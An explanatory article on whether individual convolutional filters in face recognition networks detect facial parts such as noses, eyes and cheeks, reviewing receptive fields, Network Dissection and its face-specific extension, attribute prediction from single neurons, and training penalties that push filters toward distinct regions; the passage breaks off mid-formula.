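# Testing whether convolutional filters in face recognition networks detect specific facial features

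## What a filter is, and what it would mean for it to detect a nose

Face recognition software decides whether two photographs show the same person, or identifies the person in a photograph from a list. Much of it runs on convolutional neural networks, programs that pass an image through many layers of small learned pattern-matchers called filters. These networks typically learn from millions of photographs labeled only with the person's identity, not with the positions of noses or other features. Yet researchers who examine a trained network often describe individual filters as eye detectors or nose detectors, and they disagree about whether these descriptions are accurate.

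The answer matters to anyone who has to explain what these systems do. A recognition network returns a similarity score, but as Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, the score doesn't show how the network reached it. John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar, in *Explaining Deep Face Algorithms through Visualization*, connect this opacity with unforeseen failures, hidden bias and the legal right in some places to an explanation of an automated decision. In one of their examples, a model classified a woman as male when she wore no makeup, and a heat map showed that it relied on her eyes. If single filters represented facial parts, an auditor could attribute a false match to the shape of the nose, but this explanation could sound plausible and still be wrong if the filters were mislabeled.

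### From a photograph to a template

Before the network runs, other software finds the face and five landmarks on it: the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It rotates, scales and shifts the picture to bring the landmarks as close as possible to fixed target positions, then cuts out a square called an aligned crop. The crops are 112 by 112 pixels in both *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), which presents a training method that many later systems copied, and *MobileFaceNets* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which presents a family of small networks for phones. The code file *face align*, a copy of the alignment step from the open-source project InsightFace, sets the targets at (38.3, 51.7) and (73.5, 51.5) for the eyes, (56.0, 71.7) for the nose tip, and (41.5, 92.4) and (70.7, 92.2) for the mouth corners, counting pixels across and then down from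 the top left corner. Faces reach the network in roughly this arrangement, apart from differences that rotating and scaling cannot remove, such as a head turned to the side.

A filter in the first layer is a small block of weights, commonly 3 pixels high, 3 wide and 3 deep, with one slice each for red, green and blue. The network lays the block over a patch of the crop, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the 27 products. A simpler filter, for a grey image, might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. On a patch with values of 10 on the left and 200 on the right, the sum is 3 × 200 − 3 × 10 = 570. On an evenly lit patch it is 0. This filter therefore responds to vertical edges, from dark on the left to light on the right. The network applies the same weights at every position, and the resulting grid of responses is the filter's feature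 map. A further step then changes each number, for instance by setting negative ones to zero.

Filters in the next layer do the same to the stack of feature maps from the layer before. Their weights quickly become hard for a person to interpret, because a 3 by 3 filter that takes in 512 feature maps has 4,608 of them, so filters need to be tested by their behaviour.

The maps shrink as they pass through the network. Some layers apply their filters at every second position (a stride of 2), which halves the height and width of the grid. Others use max pooling, in which each unit takes the highest response of a filter within a small neighbourhood (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*). Ozturk and colleagues give the map sizes for a ResNet, the type of network Deng and colleagues also use. The last column below assumes that an eye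 is roughly 18 pixels wide, about half the distance between the eye centres.

| Stage | Grid | Maps | Crop pixels per cell | Cells across one eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned crop | 112 × 112 | 3 colours | 1 × 1 | 18 |
| After block 1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 2 × 2 | 9 |
| After block 2 | 28 × 28 | 128 | 4 × 4 | 4 to 5 |
| After block 3 | 14 × 14 | 256 | 8 × 8 | 2 |
| After block 4 | 7 × 7 | 512 | 16 × 16 | 1 |

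The last stage holds 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers, which the network condenses into a template, here a vector of 512 numbers that represents the face. The method it uses affects what a filter's response can contribute to the template. Global average pooling takes the mean of each feature map over its 49 cells, which discards the response's location. Chen and colleagues replaced it with a weighted sum, in which every cell of every map has its own learned weight. In one of their comparisons, on face pairs with large age gaps, this raised the accuracy of an existing mobile network from 88.81% to 90.67%. Deng and colleagues use a fully connected layer, where each number in the template draws on all 25,088 inputs, which takes about 12.8 million weights. With a weighted sum or a fully connected layer, a strong response can affect the template greatly if it is in the middle of the face but hardly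 at all if it is in a corner.

To compare two faces, the software computes the cosine similarity of their templates *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top line multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products; the bottom line divides out their lengths, so that only direction counts. Similarity runs from −1 to 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at right angles, have a similarity of 0. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi, 2025) describes the usual rule that two images of one person should score near 1 and images of different people should fall below a preset threshold. Deng and colleagues' method trains towards the same end by pulling each person's templates towards a common direction and forcing a gap in angle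 between people, using an objective that does not refer to eyes or noses.

### How coarse the last map is

Researchers often look for facial parts in the late layers, where the maps are coarsest. Dividing the landmark positions by 16 gives their cells on a 7 by 7 map. The eye centres fall in row 4 from the top, columns 3 and 5, the nose tip in row 5, column 4, and the mouth corners in row 6, columns 3 and 5. All five landmarks therefore lie within a block of nine cells, and a response that peaks one cell above the nose tip is on the bridge between the eyes. Papers usually enlarge such a map to the size of the photograph and smooth it, which makes a response over the nose look far more precise than the map's 49 values allow.

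The 16 by 16 square also gives only the cell's place in the grid. A much larger area can influence the number in it. This area is the receptive field, which *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) defines as the region of the input that produces a given output. For a plain chain of layers its width is

*r* = 1 + Σ (*k* − 1) × (product of the strides of all earlier layers),

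where *k* is the width of the filters in each layer and the sum runs over the layers. One 3 by 3 layer gives a width of 3 pixels. A second on top of it gives 5, or 7 if the first has a stride of 2. Put the layer list of Chen and colleagues' main network into the formula and the last 7 by 7 map comes out at 227 pixels, twice the width of the crop. Every cell in that map, including those over the cheeks and the background, can in principle vary with the nose.

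Networks add a border of zeros around each map so that filters can work at its edge. With the usual amount of this padding, the centres of the receptive fields are at pixels 0, 16, 32 and so on up to 96, about half a cell up and to the left of the centres of 49 equal tiles covering the image. The nose tip, at 56 pixels across, lies exactly midway between two columns of centres.

The pixels in a receptive field have very unequal influence on the output. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that central pixels can reach the output by many more paths than outer ones, and that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. In their analysis, stacking *n* layers widens the theoretical field in proportion to *n*, but widens the effective field, the area with appreciable influence, only in proportion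 to √*n*. Strides also widen the effective field, and it grew during training. The area that drives a cell in a late layer is therefore probably smaller than the whole face, but how much smaller has to be measured for each network.

### Five claims inside "detects"

Disputes about detectors are partly disputes about the word. Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, ran into this with neurons in InceptionV1, an object recognition network, that respond to curved lines. They found it easy to show that strong responses go with curves. It was more contentious to say that the curve itself causes the response, that many sorts of curve will do, and that the neuron has no second function. For a face filter, "this filter detects the nose" can mean any of five things:

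1. The filter is active over the nose.
2. It responds more when a nose is present.
3. It responds little to other things.
4. Its response follows the nose when the nose moves.
5. The network uses its response to recognise people.

Activity over the nose is the easiest criterion to check. A researcher outlines the nose in each image, marks the cells where the feature map is strongest, and measures how much the two regions overlap, often by intersection over union, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. In aligned crops, the nose is nearly always in the same place, so the overlap can't show whether the filter responds to the nose or to that location.

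Testing whether a filter's response depends on a nose, and on little else, requires images with and without noses. The test needs both the hit rate (how often the filter responds when the part is there) and the false-alarm rate (how often it responds when the part is absent). An older shortcut counts a unit as an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activate it most show the same thing, but this ignores all the other images. Gale and colleagues ran 721,536 photographs through AlexNet, an object recognition network from 2012, and found that even its most selective units missed many examples of their supposed object, responded to many other things, or both. AlexNet is old and did not specialise in faces, but in a network of any age, showing that a unit responds most strongly to images of lamps does not show that it detects lamps. A unit can also respond strongly to several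 kinds of object. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Moving the nose within an image helps show whether a filter responds to the nose or to its surroundings. If an editor shifts the nose 16 pixels to the left and leaves the eyes and mouth alone, the peak of a nose filter should shift by one cell. If the filter instead responds to the patch of skin below and between two eyes, its peak would stay in place. Cammarata and colleagues did something similar with rotation. As they turned an image, the response of one curve neuron faded and that of the neuron for the next orientation rose.

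Whether the network uses what a filter detects is a further question. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review of what "representation" means across several fields, distinguish a state that carries information from one that the system uses, because a state can hold relevant information in an easily readable form and still have no effect on behaviour. To show that the network uses a filter, a researcher has to change or silence it and see whether the templates and the matches change too.

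This last claim is in some tension with the idea of a general nose detector. Nearly every face has a nose, so a filter that responded equally to all of them would be of little use in telling faces apart. To help with recognition, it should respond to some noses more than others. John and colleagues' images are consistent with this, since the last convolutional filters of VGG-Face, a recognition network from the mid-2010s, appear to respond to eyes and noses of different shapes. A fair test therefore needs many different noses, because a filter for one shape would seem inactive on a sample that lacked it.

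Activity over the nose is weak evidence by itself that a filter detects noses. Suppose a filter in the last layer gives a response of 5 in row 5, column 4, and 0 in the other 48 cells, whatever the image. A network could contain such a filter because receptive fields in late layers reach the zeros around the edges of the maps, which provide information about a cell's position. On aligned face crops, the filter would always be active over the tip of the nose. Painting out the nose, moving it, or replacing the face with a car would not change the response. Because the response is the same for everybody, it cannot help distinguish one person from another. Probably few real filters are this uninformative, but one that responds strongly to position and weakly to skin would be harder to distinguish from a nose detector.

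A test of location alone could also reject a filter that depends on the nose. The receptive field of a filter in a late layer may cover the whole crop, so the nose could affect an activation that peaks over the cheek.

Researchers hold three main views on what filters in real face recognition networks do. The first is that ordinary training on identities is enough to produce filters for facial parts, because differences in those parts help tell people apart. Yin, Tran and colleagues (2018) argue in *Towards Interpretable Face Recognition* that ordinary training doesn't stop a filter from also responding to a second structure, and that filters respond reliably to single parts only when the training makes them. The third view is that the network spreads each facial feature over many units, so tests should look at combinations of units. Researchers now try to recover these combinations with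 tools such as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a vector as a few active entries out of thousands.

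## The view that ordinary training produces filters for facial parts

Ordinary training should strengthen a filter that picks up a difference between people's eyes, noses or mouths, because such a filter reduces the network's errors. But each difference may not end up in a filter of its own, since a combination of filters could carry the same information. Researchers therefore have to examine trained networks to find out whether it does.

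A study of object recognition gives the clearest evidence that useful parts are the ones that get filters. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) tested whether filters in a version of AlexNet trained to detect objects could detect 105 labeled parts, such as wheels, heads and legs. The test treated each local peak in a feature map as a detection, fitted a box around it, and counted both correct detections and false alarms. Even after combining several filters to detect a single part, the study found that only 34 of the 105 parts emerged. In a second test, people looked at the images that activated each filter most, and for a typical object class they matched about 7% of the filters to a part.

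Recognising each class depended mostly on about nine filters, and people matched 40% of those to a part, a much higher figure than for filters overall. Filters also emerged far more often for parts that helped to identify an object than for parts that didn't. Fewer part filters emerged when the network's task depended less on object parts, as in classifying scenes.

By this reasoning, face recognition should favour filters for facial parts. But the 7% figure also shows that a network can contain some good part filters while most of its filters match nothing people have a name for.

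### Single neurons in DeepID2+

Early evidence from face recognition came from *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (Sun, Wang and Tang, 2014). Their network, DeepID2+, had four convolutional layers of 128 filters each and a final layer of 512 units, called neurons, that produced the template. They trained it on about 290,000 photographs of 12,000 people, both to name the person and to bring templates of the same person together and push those of different people apart. The training used no labels for sex, age or hair, and nothing in it encouraged each neuron to have a clear meaning.

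Sun and colleagues found that a typical face activated 292 of the 512 neurons, and that a typical neuron was active on a little over half of the 46,594 images in their validation set. Which neurons were active mattered more than how strongly they were active. When the researchers replaced every value with a 1 or a 0, accuracy at deciding whether two photographs showed the same person fell only from 98.70% to 97.67%.

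They then tested neurons one at a time on people who were not in the training data. For some individuals and some attributes, the best neuron separated the matching faces from the rest with about 97% accuracy. This measure gives both groups equal weight, so guessing would score 50%. Most entries in an older, hand-designed description of facial texture scored about that. Some neurons became active when an attribute was present, while others became inactive.

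Neurons were most selective for sex, childhood and old age, baldness and grey hair, and three broad ethnic categories. They were less selective for middle age and for black, blond or brown hair. Sun and colleagues suggest that these attributes are either visually ambiguous or less useful for recognition, because the same person often appears in photographs at different ages or with different hair colours. One would expect this pattern if training favours features that help identify people.

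DeepID2+ shows that ordinary training can produce single neurons that correspond to traits people recognise, such as sex and age. It is weaker evidence that training produces filters for facial parts, because sex and age are traits of the whole face and the neurons are in a fully connected layer, which has no feature map to show where on the face they respond.

### Filters for muscle movements

The next studies looked at convolutional filters and particular places on the face, but in networks that classify emotions. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Facial Action Units When Doing Expression Recognition?*, Khorrami, Paine and Huang (2015) trained a network on greyscale images of 96 by 96 pixels, labelled with emotions such as anger and surprise. The network had three convolutional layers, with 64, 128 and 256 filters. They wanted to know whether the filters had learned to respond to facial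 action units, the numbered muscle movements into which the psychologist Paul Ekman divided facial expressions. Action unit 12, for example, pulls up the corners of the lips, as in a smile.

For a filter in the third layer, they found the ten training images that produced the strongest responses. For each image, they kept the filter's highest response, set all the others to zero, and ran the network's operations backwards to find the pixels behind that response. They refined the picture with guided backpropagation, which also blocks the signal wherever the network was inactive during the forward pass. Several filters gave much the same picture for all ten faces, such as a wrinkled nose or the round open mouth of surprise.

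They also tested the match numerically, using labels that recorded which muscle movements each face showed. For every pairing of a filter with a movement, they took the filter's highest response to each image and built two histograms, *Q* for images with the movement and *R* for images without it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two are:

D(*Q* ‖ *R*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) log(*Q*(*x*) / *R*(*x*)),

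where the sum runs over the bars of the histogram. Suppose a filter responds strongly to 90% of faces with a wrinkled nose and to 20% of other faces. With one bar for weak responses and one for strong, the divergence is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2), or about 1.15 with natural logarithms. If the filter responded equally often to both groups, it would be 0.

Khorrami and colleagues matched each filter to the facial movement with the largest divergence. Of the ten filters they examined, three matched the lip corner puller. The other seven matched parted lips, a wrinkled nose, a raised upper eyelid, a raised chin, pressed lips, a stretched mouth and raised inner brows. In most cases the movement fitted the region in the pictures. That agreement is good evidence because the movement labels were not used to train the network.

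The test has weaknesses. Khorrami and colleagues selected ten filters out of 256 to display, so the results don't show how common such filters are. The divergence also doesn't show whether a filter responds more often to faces with a movement or to faces without it, so a filter that responded strongly to 10% of wrinkled noses and 80% of other faces would score the same 1.15. And some movements occur together, so the filter for the open mouth of surprise scored highly for both a stretched mouth and parted lips.

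Zhu, Fan and Yuan (2019), in *Explanation of CNN Mechanism Using Traditional Facial Affective Recognition*, reversed the search. They used almost the same network and the same collection of faces, but began with a muscle movement and looked for the best match among all 256 feature maps in the third layer. For each map they took the nine strongest responses to images with the movement, *R*₁ to *R*₉, and the nine strongest to images without it, *Q*₁ to *Q*₉. Their distance between the two sets simplifies to

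D = Σ (*R*ₖ − *Q*ₖ) log(*R*ₖ / *Q*ₖ).

For action unit 1, which raises the inner brows, feature map 113 had the largest distance, and the pictures traced back from it also showed raised inner brows. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the part of the network behind map 113 is the detector for that movement.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. One of the 256 maps would rank first even if none of them were a detector. Using only the nine strongest responses on each side leaves out most of the images, as the older shortcut for finding object detectors did. The formula also favours maps with large values, because multiplying all of a map's responses by ten multiplies its distance by ten. Map 113 is a good candidate for further tests, such as checking how often it responds to faces whose brows are at rest.

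It is uncertain how far these results apply to face recognition. Facial expressions of emotion are largely combinations of muscle movements, so training a network to classify emotions should strongly favor filters for those movements. A recognition network, by contrast, has to give the same answer whether or not the person is smiling. The expression studies show that filters for local facial patterns can arise without labels for those patterns, but a recognition network may well learn different filters.

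### Network Dissection

In both expression studies, someone still had to look at pictures and judge what they showed. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a measurement that they could apply to every filter in a layer. They designed it for networks that recognise objects and scenes. It needs a probing set, a collection of labeled images on which to test the filters, and theirs covers more than a thousand concepts, including 234 kinds of part. For most concepts the labels mark the exact pixels. The procedure for one filter is as follows:

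1. Run every image through the network and collect all the values in the filter's feature maps. Set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of these values exceed.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the labeled image. Bilinear interpolation fills in the new pixels with weighted averages of the nearest known values, which sit at the centres of their receptive fields.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
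4. For each concept, compute the intersection over union across the whole probing set.
5. Give the filter the concept with the highest score, as long as the score is above 0.04.

The formula in step 4 is

IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|,

where *M* is the set of pixels marked for the filter, *L* is the set labeled with the concept, and the bars count pixels. The sums run over all images that have labels of the relevant kind, such as parts. If a nose covers 600 pixels, the filter marks 500, and 300 of those lie on the nose, the union is 800 pixels and the score for that image is 300/800, or 0.375.

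The cut-off of 0.04 is far below this. Two regions of equal size reach it when they share only about 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises Bau and colleagues for giving no reason for the number, and points out that even the best examples they show score only about 0.30. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of networks much the same. That supports comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show whether the label on a particular filter is right.

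Low scores are partly a result of how the score is calculated, though. Step 1 limits each filter to marking about 0.5% of the total image area. If a nose covers 5% of every face crop, a filter that marked only nose pixels would cover a tenth of the labeled area and score about 0.10. A score of 0.05 on faces is therefore less weak than it looks, although a filter might also reach it simply by responding at the right position in an aligned crop.

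Bau and colleagues have better evidence for their labels than the scores, because they also asked people to judge the labels. The test used AlexNet trained on scenes and was limited to filters whose meaning people had already agreed on. In the last convolutional layer, the judges accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written.

A second experiment tested whether single filters are more meaningful than random mixtures of them. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 feature maps in the last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures, each a weighted sum of all the originals. They chose the weights so that the mixing was a rotation, which preserves all the information, and a matching change in the next layer would make the network give exactly the same answers as before. The mixtures matched 80% fewer concepts than the original filters did, whereas they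 should have matched as many if every direction in this space were equally meaningful.

This is the strongest evidence for the first view from any network. It shows that training aligned recognisable concepts with individual filters much more closely than the task required. The task also affected which concepts appeared. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white images developed almost no colour filters, presumably because its input contained no colour. The experiment doesn't show whether face recognition networks, which have very different training data and objectives, align facial parts with individual filters in the same way.

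### Dissecting networks trained on faces

Faces create two problems for Network Dissection. A nose, a pointy nose and a wrinkled nose occupy almost the same pixels, so measuring overlap hardly distinguishes them. Traits such as age also have no particular location. Teotia, Lapedriza and Ostadabbas (2022), in *Interpreting Face Inference Models using Hierarchical Network Dissection*, extended the method to handle both.

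Their probing set, the Face Dictionary, has 12 global concepts and 38 local ones. The global concepts have 11,000 images and consist of four age bands, two genders, four ethnicities and two skin tones. The local concepts have 24,632 images and include parts (such as the left cheek), attributes (such as a pointy nose) and action units (such as the nose wrinkler). They fall into five regions: eyes, cheeks, nose, mouth and chin.

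The original labels for attributes and action units record only that a face has a feature, so Teotia and colleagues had to estimate where it was. They found facial landmarks with a program, fitted an ellipse to the area where the concept should be, and used the ellipse as the mask. The masks are therefore approximate. For example, the mask for rosy cheeks covers where the cheeks should be rather than the actual patches of red.

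#### The three stages

The first stage looks for global concepts. To test a filter for gender, the method records the highest value in the filter's feature map for each of the *N* gender images, then ranks the images from 1 for the lowest value to *N* for the highest. Each concept *s* receives a rank-weighted score:

score(*s*) = (1 / *N*ₛ) × Σ (rank × highest value),

where the sum runs over the *N*ₛ images of that concept. Dividing each score by the total for the group turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.

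Suppose the highest values are 0.9 and 0.6 for two women and 0.5 and 0.4 for two men. The women's score is (4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.6) / 2 = 2.7, and the men's is (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.4) / 2 = 0.7. The women's share is 2.7 / 3.4, or 0.79. Teotia and colleagues call these shares probabilities, but they compare the responses to the two groups, so 0.79 does not mean that the label has a 79% chance of being correct.

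Real filters rarely separate the groups so clearly, so Teotia and colleagues chose lenient cut-offs. For age and ethnicity, a share has to exceed 0.30, where four equal shares would each be 0.25. For gender and skin tone, it has to exceed 0.55, where two equal shares would each be 0.5. A filter passes the gender test if its score for one gender is more than about 22% higher than for the other.

The second stage assigns the filter to a region of the face. It runs ordinary Network Dissection with the local concepts, finds the concept with the highest intersection over union, and keeps only that concept's region. If "pointy nose" scores highest, the filter is assigned to the nose region but doesn't yet have a label.

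The third stage compares all the concepts in that region. It computes the same rank-weighted scores, multiplies each by the concept's intersection over union, and converts the results into shares. A concept passes if its share exceeds 1.5/*K*, where *K* is the number of concepts in the region. With ten concepts, an equal share would be 0.10 and the cut-off would be 0.15. More than one concept can pass, so a filter can have several labels.

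#### What the method found

Teotia and colleagues applied the method to six networks, two of them trained for face recognition. For each network, the table gives its performance on its own task and the facial region that received the most filters.

| Network | Task | Performance | Region with most filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | Recognition | 99.6% accuracy | Cheeks |
| FairFace | Recognition | 86.8% accuracy | Cheeks |
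| Age | Age estimation | Average error of 6.64 years | Cheeks |
| Gender | Gender classification | 90.8% accuracy | Cheeks |
| Smile | Smile classification | 91.2% accuracy | Cheeks |
| Beauty | Predicting people's beauty ratings | Mean squared error of 0.137 | Eyes |

In most of the networks, Teotia and colleagues' method gave at least one label to roughly 70–80% of the filters in the deeper layers, while the original method labeled around 50–60%. They warn that the comparison isn't strictly fair, because only their method can assign global concepts. A filter with a share of 0.56 for one gender counts towards the higher figure even if it matches no part of the face. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to how many filters overlap with a local concept, though it still depends on the 0.04 cut-off.

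The two recognition networks fit neither range well. FaceNet, which was trained on millions of images, had filters for most of the local concepts, at several depths. FairFace was trained on about 100,000 images and was one of the two networks with the lowest coverage. Few of its layers reached 50%, and most of its local labels were for large areas of the face. This fits the idea that part filters develop as a network becomes good at recognition. But the two networks also differ in architecture, and two networks are too few to separate the effects of training data, architecture and recognition performance.

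The number of cheek filters is surprising, since cheeks seem less distinctive than eyes or noses. Teotia and colleagues found very few filters for nose concepts and noted that both methods tend to detect concepts that cover a large area. Later evidence suggests that recognition networks depend a good deal on the nose. In 2025, Borsukiewicz and colleagues mapped which pixels contributed most to the similarity between two photographs of the same person in nine existing recognition networks, including one with the same design and training set as FaceNet. Nose areas made up 18.9–29.7% of the most important regions, though the maps combine all the filters in a layer and so can't show what any single filter does. A simpler explanation for the cheek filters is that a coarse response overlaps more easily with a large ellipse than with a small one.

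Unit 142, a filter in the gender network, shows how much the label can depend on the method. By overlap alone, its best match was "5 o'clock shadow", with an intersection over union of 0.1914, compared with 0.1109 for "rosy cheeks". After the third stage the order reversed, with a share of 0.2276 for rosy cheeks and 0.1884 for the shadow. Dividing each share by its overlap gives the relative size of the rank-weighted scores, and the score for rosy cheeks is about twice as high. The filter covered the area of stubble more accurately but responded more strongly to faces with rosy cheeks.

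Teotia and colleagues rightly use this case to argue that overlap alone gives an incomplete picture, but it doesn't follow that unit 142 detects rosy cheeks. They note elsewhere that rosy cheeks appear mostly in images of women, and stubble mostly on men. In a network trained to tell women from men, a filter that responded to the lower face of any woman could produce the same numbers. It seems fairly safe to say that the unit responds to the cheek region, because both labels belong to the cheeks, but it is much less certain which feature it detects there.

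Another experiment supports the link between training and filters more directly. When Teotia and colleagues made eyeglasses an increasingly reliable clue to gender in the training images, the number of filters assigned to the eye region increased.

Any fixed dictionary limits what these methods can find, since a filter for nostril shape would get no label if the dictionary didn't include nostrils. In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) describe reliance on preset labels and manual inspection as a common limitation of earlier work on face recognition, and they search with free-form text descriptions instead. But they apply these descriptions to sparse features of the template, so their results don't show which convolutional filters respond to which facial parts.

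### Predicting attributes from a single neuron

Another way to test a recognition network is to measure how much its filters' responses reveal about a person, regardless of where the filters are active. Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, trained a 50-layer ResNet to identify people, then used its internal activations to predict 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person wore a hat or had a big nose. They repeated the training six times from different random starting points.

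One layer can produce more than 800,000 numbers for a face, too many for most simple classifiers. Diniz and Schwartz therefore used partial least squares, which combines the numbers into a few weighted sums that vary closely with the attribute. They trained a classifier on eight of these sums per face, using 2,048 faces, half of them with the attribute. They also scored each original number by its contribution to the sums and trained new classifiers on only the highest-scoring numbers.

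Diniz and Schwartz use "neuron" to mean one cell of one feature map, which is a filter's response at a single position. The table compares the best neuron, the best filter with its whole feature map, and the best complete layer. The last column gives results for versions of the same networks that they retrained on the attribute labels. All figures are percent accuracy on test images.

| Attribute | One neuron | One filter | Whole layer | Retrained on attributes |
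|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 96.2 | 96.4 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| Eyeglasses | 96.1 | 96.7 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| Wearing a hat | 96.3 | 95.1 | 97.5 | 98.9 |
| Wearing lipstick | 89.6 | 89.9 | 92.1 | 93.7 |
| Narrow eyes | 75.2 | 72.4 | 71.3 | 85.6 |
| Big nose | 68.7 | 69.6 | 72.6 | 83.9 |
| Pointy nose | 65.3 | 62.6 | 65.3 | 76.6 |
| Average of all 40 | 77.4 | 79.5 | 83.1 | 90.2 |

On average, one neuron scored within six percentage points of an entire layer. Diniz and Schwartz found that very few neurons scored highly for sex, which suggests that the network concentrated this information in a few places. In the last layers, however, eight neurons did much worse than the full layer for most attributes. They suggest that neurons there may begin to specialise in identities, which would spread the information about any one attribute over many neurons.

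The changes with depth also fit the argument from usefulness. Accuracy in predicting blur, pale skin and an open mouth declined in deeper layers, as expected if the network discards details that vary between photographs of the same person. Eyeglasses and hats remained easy to predict. Diniz and Schwartz think this is because people in the training set tended to wear the same accessories across photographs, which made the accessories a clue to identity.

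The results are weaker for facial parts. Single neurons predicted sex, eyeglasses and hats best, and the two nose attributes were among those they predicted worst. The complete layer did no better on pointy noses than one neuron did, so the poor result is not a sign that information about noses was spread across the layer. The labels may be part of the problem, since "pointy" is a matter of opinion and even the retrained networks reached only 76.6%. The test would also miss a filter that responded equally to every nose, because it detects only differences between noses.

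A good prediction doesn't show what a neuron responds to. Most people who wear lipstick in photographs are women, so a neuron that separates men from women would predict lipstick fairly well without responding to lips.

Diniz and Schwartz also found that some neurons indicate eyeglasses with a low response, which is a problem for several of the earlier methods. For each of the eight neurons in one layer that were most informative about eyeglasses, they averaged the 100 faces that activated it most and the 100 that activated it least. Eyeglasses did not always appear in the first average. Some neurons in DeepID2+ similarly stopped responding when a particular attribute was present. Network Dissection keeps only the top 0.5% of responses, and the expression studies traced only the strongest ones back to pixels. These methods could miss a filter that signals a facial feature by responding less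 to it, or name the filter after whatever activates it when the feature is absent.

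## The view that filters attach to facial parts only when training makes them

After ordinary training, a filter can respond to two facial structures, such as the eyebrows and the corners of the mouth. Yin and colleagues add that one structure may activate several filters. They considered labelling facial parts and training filters to match the labels, but judged this expensive and probably worse for recognition than letting the network learn its own features. Instead, they added two penalties to ordinary training and compared the resulting filters with those of the same network trained without the penalties.

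### Two penalties

The main experiments used CASIA-Net, a fairly small network, and 493,456 photographs of 10,575 people. Yin and colleagues resized feature maps from three depths to a common grid of 24 by 24 cells and stacked them, so that 320 new filters could draw on both fine and coarse detail. Each new filter produces one map, and the average of that map is the filter's single entry in the 320-number template. Each cell covers 4 by 4 pixels of a 96-by-96-pixel image, so the maps are finer than the last maps of a typical ResNet.

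Training works by reducing a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. The spatial activation diversity loss (the "spatial loss" below) raises this number when two filters are active in the same places. For filters *i* and *j* with response maps ψᵢ and ψⱼ, it squares the cosine similarity of the maps and adds up the results over all pairs:

L = Σ ( ⟨ψᵢ, ψⱼ⟩ / (‖ψᵢ‖ ‖ψⱼ‖) )², for *i* ≠ *j*.

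This is the measure used to compare templates, applied here to maps. If two maps of four cells are (5, 0, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0, 0), their term is 1, the maximum. If the second is (0, 0, 4, 0), the term is 0. Blurring the maps slightly before the comparison makes peaks in neighbouring cells count as overlapping too, so training pushes the peaks further apart. Another term penalises filters with similar weights.

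Both terms come from AnchorNet, an earlier system that learned a separate set of filters for each category of object. A separate set for each person would be impractical with thousands of people, so Yin and colleagues trained one set for everyone.

The formula rewards filters for being active in different places, but it doesn't refer to noses or eyes. Because responses can be negative, filters can also earn this reward while active in the same places. For example, the maps (1, 1) and (1, −1) occupy the same two cells but have a cosine similarity of 0. Only measurement can show whether the filters are active in different places and whether those places are facial parts.

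The spatial loss also needs maps with clear peaks. Ordinary averaging doesn't encourage these, because many weak responses can add up to as much as one strong one. Using only the highest value had slightly reduced AnchorNet's accuracy. As a compromise, Yin and colleagues kept the 24 values furthest from zero in each map, set the other 552 to zero, and then took the average. The 24 values can come from anywhere in the map.

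The feature activation diversity loss (the "occlusion loss") compares the template of a face *I* with that of the same face after a rectangle has covered a small area, *Î*:

L = Σ τᵢ |fᵢ(*I*) − fᵢ(*Î*)|,

where fᵢ is entry *i* of the template. The switch τᵢ is 1 for the 260 entries that change least and 0 for the other 60. Training thus pushes 260 entries to ignore the covered area and leaves 60 free to depend on it. Suppose a template had five entries, which changed by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.7, and the switch was on for the first three. The loss would be 0.06 however much the last two changed. The network also has to identify the covered face from the 260 stable entries alone, so it can't satisfy the loss by making them uninformative.

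The number 60 was a design choice. The longer 2019 thesis version of the work describes a variant with a fixed cut-off for how much an entry could change. With that variant, Yin and colleagues found that covering the forehead affected one filter, covering a cheek affected 41, and covering the eyes, nose or mouth affected about 80 on average. Giving every region 60 filters probably doesn't match how much each region helps with recognition.

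The method uses some knowledge of facial layout, although it needs no labels for facial parts. The researchers located 68 landmarks on each face and warped the rectangle to fit, so that it covered the same area on all 64 faces in a training batch. This indirectly gave the network some information about which areas correspond from one face to the next.

### Where the peaks fall

To see what the penalties had done, Yin and colleagues ran 1,000 test faces through each network and recorded where each filter's response was highest and where it was lowest. They used landmarks to move these peaks to the matching points on a standard frontal face, so that a turned head wouldn't count as a change of part. They then averaged each filter's peak locations, giving more weight to stronger peaks. The spread of the 320 averages is

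d = (1/320) Σ ‖cᵢ − c‖,

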